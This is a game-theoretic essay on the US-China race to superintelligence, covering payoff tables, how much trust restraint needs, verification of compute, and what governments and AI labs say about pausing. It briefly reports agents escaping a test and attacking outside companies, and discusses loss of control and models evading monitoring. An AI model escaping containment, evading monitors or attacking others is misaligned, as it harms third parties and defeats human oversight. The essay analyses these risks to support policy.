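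Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put their doubts into a payoff table. They begin with the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0. They lower P, the payoff when both countries race, to 1 because a race is dangerous. They lower T, the payoff for racing alone, to 3 because the prize is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 from either choice. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so any suspicion that the rival will race is enough to justify racing. If T fell below 3, a country would have a positive reason to hold back when its rival does. They also leave S, the payoff for holding back alone, at 0, though they note elsewhere that defeat is much less terrible if the winner can't dominate. If S rose above 1, holding back would be the better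 reply to a racing rival.

Followers can also catch up by training their models on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation, or by stealing the model itself. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies are at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of security, and only the top level would reliably keep out the most capable states. Katzke and Futerman think China will keep pace with an American project if it can steal the results, and may attack the project if it can't. Either way, T is lower than it looks, although AI might eventually help companies defend themselves.

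Inventing a technology may matter less than spreading it. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued this in 2023 from the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed economies and armies as people slowly learned to use them everywhere. Katzke and Futerman accept that AGI might follow this pattern, in which case a country needn't be at the frontier to stay competitive. But if a superintelligence could design factories and run laboratories, spreading it might not take decades, and past technologies would be a poor guide.

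The main reply to all these doubts is that if AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become a huge one. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that being months behind might mean never catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and that nobody can use an AI they don't control to dominate the world. This risk reduces the value of a rapid race but doesn't remove it.

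We shouldn't estimate the prize and the danger of AI separately, because both may depend on how fast it progresses. Suppose a catastrophe has a value of −50. If progress is slow, winning is worth 1 and the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent. If progress is explosive, winning is worth 10 and the risk is 30 per cent. Being the only side to build is then worth about 0.5 in the slow case and −8 in the explosive one. Someone who combines the large prize with the small risk would put the value above 9, which is wrong in both cases.

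### How far apart are the United States and China?

Whether the winner would have a large lead depends partly on how far apart the rivals are now. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models were 4 to 14 months behind, with an average of seven. It also found that in 2026 the best models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. On some measures, there is hardly any gap between American and Chinese models. According to a Stanford University report quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March.

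But models with similar general scores can differ greatly in the abilities that matter for conflict. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July (Associated Press, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). In the same month, a British and American study of hacking ability gave it a score of 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). If a lead in hacking could be decisive, that result matters more than the general rankings.

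The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has roughly as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines chip sales figures with the site's likely power supply, which Cottier and Bye worked out from the size and number of cooling units in satellite photographs. The site is probably among the largest in China, but has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

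This covers only one site in each country, so we can't use it to compare the countries as a whole. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) project in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that China will have more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, compared with America's 56. But many of these data centres don't contain AI chips, and China is weakest in chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

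China has stayed within months of the United States with far fewer chips. This suggests that discoveries spread quickly and that a lead is hard to keep, which lowers g. It also suggests that the United States might lose less by pausing than people fear. If Chinese companies keep up partly by copying American models, they would have less to copy during a pause. A seven-month pause would let China catch up only if it could keep advancing at full speed on its own.

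The same figures can support racing. If AIs do most of the research, a country with more chips can run more of them, and the American lead could start to grow. That would raise g for the United States and l for China. The United States would also become the likely winner, and might then prefer a race to a ban if the risk of catastrophe were low. China would have more reason to want a ban, or to sabotage the American project while it still could.

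### More than two players

Governments buy weapons, but companies are building the most capable AI. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes how three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete at the frontier while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. One of the Chinese companies, the food delivery company Meituan, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model was among the three most used on a large online marketplace.

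Dominance is harder to establish with more players, because building must be the better choice for every combination of the others' choices. But players may still build when it isn't dominant. In the two-player stag hunt in an earlier section, a state should build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is more than one in eight, or 12.5 per cent. Suppose instead that it has several rivals, each with a 5 per cent chance of building, and that one builder is enough to do the full damage. If the rivals choose independently, the chance that at least one builds is 5 per cent with one rival, 10 per cent with two and 14 per cent with three. With three rivals, building is therefore the better choice, even though every player would prefer that nobody built and no rival has become more likely to build.

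Extra players can also make it less attractive to join a race that has already begun. In the earlier example, winning was worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −10. The table is based on a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if the country stays out, and an equal chance of winning for each racer.

| Rivals already racing | Chance of winning | Highest risk at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19% |
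| 3 | 25% | 15% |
| 9 | 10% | 12% |

A tenth racer probably won't win, so it should stay out if joining would raise the risk by more than 2 points. But it might add very little risk, since nine others are already racing.

Agreements are harder with many players because there are more possible cheats to watch, and a company that speeds up to punish one of them threatens all the others. Stopping the race by stopping a single project is also harder. Gul points out that China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed badly, and the same would be true if someone sabotaged them.

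However, AI companies are subject to governments, while the states that built rival navies had no authority above them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may be unable to trust each other to slow down, but one American law could bind all three, with courts to enforce it. China could do the same with its dozens of companies. An agreement between the two governments might then cover nearly everyone at the frontier. This would require governments that want to slow their own companies down, and a company that expects such a law has a reason to hurry before it passes.

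There may also be fewer serious players than companies with good models. If superintelligence requires enormous data centres, most of the dozens of companies Gul mentions can't build it soon. If better methods make it cheap, many more could, and an agreement between two governments would leave out more of the players.

### Power at home

A country that wins an ordinary arms race still needs thousands of soldiers to use its weapons, and they can refuse to attack their fellow citizens. Someone with a superintelligence might not need soldiers. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would give the same advantage at home to whoever controlled it, whether that was a company, the head of a project or part of the security services. A coup would then be far more likely to succeed, so an American victory in the race could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

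This lowers T for the country as a whole, and it can change the decision even if the AI stays under control. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. It should therefore build. Now suppose that even a superintelligence that stayed under control might end American democracy, which the United States considers equally bad. If the chance of that is above 11 per cent, the total risk from building is above 20 per cent, and the United States should not build.

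Someone who favours racing could reply that tyranny at home would be easier to reverse than foreign domination. If Americans thought it half as bad, the chance of it would have to be above 22 per cent. If China were certain to build, the United States would do better to build too, unless building were certain to lead to tyranny at home. The danger of tyranny at home therefore weakens the temptation to build alone much more than the fear of being left behind.

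It may attract the people who would hold the power. A president or company head who expected to control the AI could have a higher T than before, while almost everyone else in the country had a lower one.

How a country builds AI also matters a great deal. Katzke and Futerman want any superintelligence to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Designing those principles and deciding who may change them would take years of public argument, but a race favours a small group working fast and in secret.

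## How much trust would restraint on AI need, and could it be checked?

Even if the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, the United States and China might both race, because a government that doubts its rival will hold back may build even though it would prefer that neither did. How much doubt it can tolerate before it builds depends on the payoffs.

Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. If the country holds back too, it expects pR + (1 − p)S. If it builds, it expects pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better when p is above

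p* = (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T))

P − S is what the country loses by holding back if its rival is building, and R − T is what it loses by building if its rival is holding back. In the earlier stag hunt with ordinary weapons, these losses were 7 and 1, so p* is seven-eighths.

### How sure would each side have to be?

Katzke and Futerman think that states could manage with much less confidence than that. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their payoff table, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

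Game theorists normally write the row player's payoff first. Read that way, the table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, so holding back would be dominant and neither country would need to trust the other. The table fits the description of the game only if the column player's payoff comes first, so that the builder gets the 2. T, R, P and S are then 2, 10, 1 and 0, and p* is 1/(1 + 8), or one-ninth. A country should therefore hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 per cent chance that its rival will.

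p* is so low because the table scores being left behind as barely worse than racing (0 instead of 1). But Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If being left behind scored −71 instead of 0, p* would be 90 per cent. The low figure could still be right if a race would be nearly as bad as defeat, since it might end in war or loss of control. But the result would then depend on how close together two terrible outcomes are, and we can't learn that from the table.

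They also write that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual building widens, but this isn't always true. A country that feared only its rival's AI would subtract the same amount from P and S. If it subtracted 100, the gap would grow from 9 to 109, but p* would still be one-ninth. It would need less trust only if it also feared its own AI.

The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* includes that fear. Winning is worth W, catastrophe costs |D|, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability q. P − S is then (1 − q)W, and R − T is q|D| − (1 − q)W, so

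p* = (1 − q)W/(q|D|)

| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed if catastrophe is 10 times as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if it is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | even certainty isn't enough | 19% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 15% | 57% | 6% |
| 20% | 40% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

In the middle column, the stag hunt begins at a risk of about 9 per cent. Just above that point, a country should hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. It would lose very little by building alone, so even a small chance of being left behind would make it build. At a risk of 20 per cent, it should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably build.

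The one-round model by Abraham and colleagues behaves the same way. Its p* is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared harm, c. If the gain is 20 and c is 30, a country needs to be 67 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If c is 21, it needs to be 95 per cent sure.

The worse it would be to lose the race, the more confident a side must be that its rival will also hold back. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed rises from 40 to 67 per cent.

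For both governments to hold back, both need to be worried about AI, and each also needs to know that the other is. Suppose A puts the risk at 10 per cent, so it needs to be 90 per cent sure that B will hold back before it does the same. If A thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that B's leaders put the risk at only 5 per cent, and would therefore build whatever A did, it can't be more than 85 per cent sure that B will hold back. So A builds, even if B's leaders actually agree with A about the risk. If B knows about A's doubts, it has a reason to build too.

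### Why a promise might not help

Governments could promise each other to hold back, but the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in a 1990 paper, *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, that such a promise may carry no information. In his example, each player gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both build. If only one builds, that player gets 8 and the other gets 0.

Whether a player plans to hold back or build, it does better if the other holds back. It gets 9 instead of 0 if it holds back, and 8 instead of 7 if it builds. It would therefore promise to hold back in either case, so the listener can't tell from the promise what it plans to do.

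If the winner of an AI race gains at the loser's expense, a country that has decided to race would rather race alone, so it has a reason to lie about its plans. Some stag hunts don't create this incentive. In Conitzer's example of the flammable house, a tenant who has already decided to light candles doesn't care whether the other tenant does too, and so has no reason to lie.

Talking may still help, because in a stag hunt A does best to keep a promise of restraint if B believes it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma A would do best to break it. Two governments that both want to hold back, and are unsure only whether the other has thought of it, could learn something from a conversation. But the listener in Aumann's example has to risk losing 7 to gain 1, and a conversation is weak evidence for taking that risk.

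Katzke and Futerman agree that a public promise is weak, since a government that breaks one loses only some credibility, which matters little when its survival is at stake. They suggest that two states could come to trust each other much more by showing that they are reliably rational. Aumann's example makes this doubtful, because a rational player who doubts the other's restraint should build. A state can therefore be sure that its rival is rational and still have good reason to fear it.

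A government can reveal more about its intentions by doing something that a cheat wouldn't do. Suppose winning is worth 10 and a catastrophe is a loss of 100. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent expects −20 if both sides build and 0 if both hold back, so it would give up as much as 20 to be believed. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent, and plans to cheat, expects −5 if both build and 4.5 if it builds alone, so it would give up as much as 9.5 to fool its rival. Only the first government would make a sacrifice of 15, so that would distinguish the two, but it is more than winning the race is worth.

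A less expensive signal of restraint is credible only if sending it hurts a government that plans to cheat more than one that plans to hold back. Dismantling a data centre, for example, would lose either government the income from the site, but it would also reduce a racing government's chance of winning.

### Restraint until AGI arrives

An AI race may end before anyone can retaliate against a cheat. Abraham and colleagues model a longer contest in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, ending the game. In one version, both countries follow the plan Nash described, staying at the baseline pace until either accelerates and then accelerating for good.

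Let a be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and h the value of a head start, meaning what a country gains by accelerating alone if AGI arrives while it is ahead. If countries earn the same from ordinary AI at either pace, the RAND condition for restraint reduces to

c > ah

In the one-round game, c has to be larger than h. Restraint is easier in the repeated game because a cheat is ahead for only one round, and AGI will probably not arrive in that round. But the race that cheating sets off lasts until AGI arrives, so both countries are certain to suffer the harm. With h at 20 and a 10 per cent chance of arrival, c only has to be above 2. Restraint can therefore hold in the example with c at 10 if the countries choose repeatedly, even though it is a prisoner's dilemma when they choose once.

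If the chance of arrival were 50 per cent, c would have to be above 10, and restraint would fail. This suggests that an agreement could hold while AGI seemed far away and break down when both sides thought it was close. A country that foresaw the breakdown might cheat earlier. The model can't show this directly, because it assumes that the chance of arrival is the same in every round and, less plausibly, that it is the same whether or not the countries accelerate.

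Commercial income can undo restraint here too. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of arrival, accelerating becomes worthwhile if the faster pace would earn each country about 0.9 more per round from ordinary AI, even when both accelerate.

These results assume that each country finds out after every round what the other did. If discovery takes longer, AGI is more likely to arrive while the country that cheated is still ahead. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10 per cent in each round, it is 47 per cent over six rounds and 52 per cent over seven. With h at 20 and c at 10, cheating is therefore the better choice if the rival takes seven rounds to notice. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs robust ways for each country to check on the other.

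### How good would inspection have to be?

Suppose a country thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is holding back. It sends inspectors who would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time, and they find nothing. Out of 100 such rivals, 60 would be holding back and 40 would be cheating, and the inspectors would miss 8 of the cheats. The country should now be 60/68, or 88 per cent, sure that its rival is holding back.

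The next table shows how often inspectors would have to catch a cheat for a clean report to be reassuring enough to justify restraint. It assumes that catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good and that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed | Detection rate needed if the country starts 60% sure | Detection rate needed if it starts 20% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
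| 10% | 90% | 83% | 97% |
| 15% | 57% | none | 81% |
| 20% | 40% | none | 63% |
| 50% | 10% | none | none |

Katzke and Futerman argue that cooperation is possible even if checking is far from perfect. They are right if the risk of catastrophe is high, or if governments think extinction is a hundred times as bad as winning is good. But if a suspicious government thinks the risk is 10 per cent and catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, cooperation would require inspectors to miss no more than about one cheat in 36.

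If the risk is below about 9 per cent, even perfect inspection isn't enough, because a country would gain by building alone unless it faced some penalty. As one possible penalty, Katzke and Futerman discuss the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. They think that enforcing a ban would rarely require this, since no state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that others weren't building it. That is true of governments that believe they are in a stag hunt, but a government that thinks the danger is small would still want to build superintelligence even if it trusted the others not to.

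### What inspectors could see

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates several tasks for inspectors. They would have to locate the AI chips, check that nobody is using the known chips for a large training run, and confirm that a model's safety test results are genuine.

Finding the largest collections of chips is probably the easiest of these, because they need huge buildings, a lot of electricity and rows of cooling equipment. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need so much construction that satellites would easily spot it. Satellites can already photograph these sites, so checking this way reveals no new secrets. States could protect other secrets by keeping the computers that train AI separate from those that run military systems.

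But satellites reveal much less about what happens inside a data centre. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate of the computing power at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is almost four times their lowest. Photographs also can't show which programs the chips are running. A data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to run thousands of copies of a secret model for research. A secret AI project could pass for civilian work, as the Soviet biological weapons laboratories did.

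Even inspectors inside the building would be unable to see some things. A better training method may be a few pages of notes or an idea in a researcher's memory. A finished model fits on a handful of hard drives, so a government that promised to delete the model could hide a copy. An agreement is therefore much easier to check if it begins before anyone has built a dangerous model.

### How small can a dangerous project be?

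Katzke and Futerman write in a note that controlling superintelligence would become harder if better algorithms made training runs much smaller. Two years later, on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the training took, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

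A rough calculation suggests that such a run might be easy to hide. An H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 29,000 of them could do 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. They would use around 40 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the data centre capacity projected for the United States. The Huawei site could do the same run in about five weeks, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in two and a half days.

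So a government might be able to use part of a known data centre, or chips that inspectors had failed to count, without building anything new. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors accounted for 97 per cent of them, the missing 30,000 would be enough. The inspectors would have only about three months to find them.

The next day, backslashN (2026) wrote in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this was really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish their methods freely, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its designers had hoped.

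Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, was less pessimistic. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and its strongest ones may have needed more computing. Nesov guesses that the company's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would keep about 430,000 H100s busy for 100 days. A training run of that size would be very hard to hide. An agreement would have to be based on an estimate of how much computing a dangerous model would take, and none of the models released so far is a superintelligence. A secret project would also need computing power for experiments, unless it could copy others' methods.

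Katzke and Futerman's claim therefore still holds for the largest projects, but it is now a weaker basis for a lasting ban. If better methods cut the computing a run needs by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would take fewer than 400 in four years. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites, or the agreement would have to restrict the research that lets smaller sites do the same work.

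McCandlish similarly argued that a domestic law that applies only above 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models. For that reason, Anthropic has since June recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for deciding which developers to regulate. With a limit that low, inspectors would have to look for sites with about 2,900 chips.

### Checking the model instead of the building

An agreement could limit what models can do, regardless of how much computing was used to build them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents this idea as a response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before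 further training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

A model can improve a great deal with little change in its loss. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone could therefore push companies to focus more on the later stage of training, which Kaplan warns could bring its own dangers. Anthropic proposes testing finished models for their abilities and for whether they can evade monitoring. It would also measure how much of the work on new systems is done by AI, and give independent evaluators access to its internal processes.

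If rival countries gave each other that kind of access, inspectors could learn too much, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. An inspector who could study a model closely enough to be sure what it does might also learn how to copy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that proves one side is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. It notes that checks acceptable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets.

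*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify several possible agreements. Its assumptions about the technology and the politics are deliberately pessimistic, which is sensible because a scheme has to convince the more suspicious of the two governments. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

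A trusted device could protect secrets by rerunning a small sample of a data centre's work and reporting only whether the results match what the owner declared. But AI chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so a mismatch may not mean that the owner lied. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this as one of the detailed problems that designers have to solve, along with finding hidden flaws planted in large numbers of chips and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments.

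That report proposes six layers of checks, and several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each of the six had a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and they worked independently, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. That would satisfy the government in the table that starts 60 per cent sure and puts the risk at 10 per cent. If any trick that defeated one check also defeated the others, the combined chance would be only 30 per cent.

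The governments would also have to agree on what to check. A pledge not to build superintelligence is hard to test. It is easier to test a claim that no building outside a given list contains more than 1,000 AI chips, because an inspector could find one that does. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. It considers checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and finds that some methods are more mature than others. It calls for more research and testing, including research that both countries can trust. A monitoring device designed in only one country would do little to reassure the other, even if it worked well.

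## What do governments and AI companies believe about the race, and what do they do?

Everyone at the frontier of AI is building, and most say that their rivals force them to. They would say the same in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A company or government that asks for a limit on both sides is probably not in deadlock. To show that it was in a stag hunt, it would have to stop once it was sure its rival had stopped, even if nobody could punish it for continuing. This is hard to observe because nobody at the frontier has yet been sure that the others had stopped.

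### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument covers both a rival that builds and one that holds back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him calling a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake, so their temptation to cheat will grow with their fear.

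That is probably true, but it doesn't settle which one matters more. In the essay's model, the level of risk above which the race becomes a stag hunt depends only on the ratio between the two stakes. Suppose a government has a threshold of 10 per cent, then starts to take AI more seriously and decides that both stakes are ten times larger than it thought. Its threshold is still 10 per cent. If it also raises its estimate of the risk from 1 to 15 per cent, it has moved from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

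J.D. Vance, the American vice president, argued from the case where the rival builds. In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He didn't say what he would want if China did pause, just as Truman's advisers in 1950 didn't say what they would want if the Soviet Union held back.

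In October 2025, the signatories of a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

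The advantage to China is a reason to build if China builds. But slower innovation and more bureaucracy would be drawbacks of a ban even if China joined it, so they belong to b. Someone who cared mainly about those drawbacks would be in deadlock. The reply is also about a country that stops alone, which the signatories hadn't asked for.

Official American documents mix the same reasons. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents winning the race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. President Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs could reshape the balance of power and "spark entirely new industries". In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he credited America's lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with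 burdensome regulation. New industries and a favourable balance of power are worth having whatever China does, so these reasons sound more like a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock than a stag hunt. But the documents are about AI in general, and ordinary AI probably is a deadlock, so they don't show how the government would rank a ban on superintelligence alone.

The United States has also tried to slow China down, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips since October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy came to combine these restrictions with helping American companies pursue AGI. A government might restrict chips only because it fears being left behind, or because it wants to lead alone, and Chinese officials cannot easily tell which motive the United States has.

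### Companies that ask for a brake

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but weren't asking for a slowdown yet.

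The signatories included senior people, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also backed the effort as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but anyone who slowed down alone would risk defeat. Those two conditions (R > P and P > S) also hold in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would also speed up if the others slowed down (T > R), and Axios's description doesn't establish that. The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure", which doesn't establish it either.

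Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that surviving would require coordination to slow the race. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, in a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and said that both it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. People who believe this would presumably not want their own company to race alone, but most of them don't make that decision.

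### Dario Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei helps decide what Anthropic does as its chief executive. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it substantially. He argued that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He also named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His argument relies on the extra premise that the rival will build regardless.

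By September, Amodei wanted to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked outside companies. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment research.

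Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. This reason had nothing to do with rivals. In the game, R was then no better than P, because a joint pause would have delayed the benefits and added little safety. If he is right that researchers can now use the time, R has risen, and the game has changed from deadlock to either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

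His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by that night, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out against slowing down two days earlier. (Nvidia sells chips to most of the racers, so a slowdown would cost it money whoever was ahead.) The companies' agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they would slow down themselves, since a company that meant to cheat would also want the others to slow down.

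In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

The first of these reasons depends on what China does, but the second would apply even if China stopped too. So Amodei seems to be in a deadlock game over a complete halt, though he wants a joint slowdown. His promise to stop if AI couldn't be safe implies that he would hold back whatever anyone else did if the risk were high enough, which would make the game harmony. These views are consistent because the game depends on the size of the risk and on whether "holding back" means slowing down or stopping.

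Anthropic also wants the United States to keep its lead. In a policy paper on two possible futures for 2028, it argues that the United States is most likely to reach an understanding with China on safety if it first tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. China would have less reason to race if it had little hope of winning, but the United States would also have less reason to agree to a limit if it were sure of winning. China may also hear the proposal as a demand that it lose first and negotiate afterwards. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that Americans will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy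 and alliances.

### What the slowdown costs Anthropic

Alongside the November essay, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

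*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The last two rows assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the rapid advance that the group expects.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
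|---|---|
| Anthropic puts off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for research | about 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A law requires a wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay sets the company back only a few days because its other research continues in the meantime. (Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the setback.) Epoch AI found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind, and two or three days are about 1 per cent of that. The proposed law could close half or more of the gap if it bound only American companies and China could advance at full speed on its own. Anthropic can therefore accept its own delay without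 knowing China's plans, but the United States would need to consider them before adopting the law.

A delay that small is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants, because a company that fully intended to win could also make it. The outside evaluators are better evidence, because a company that planned to break an agreement in secret would have good reason not to give outsiders that much access.

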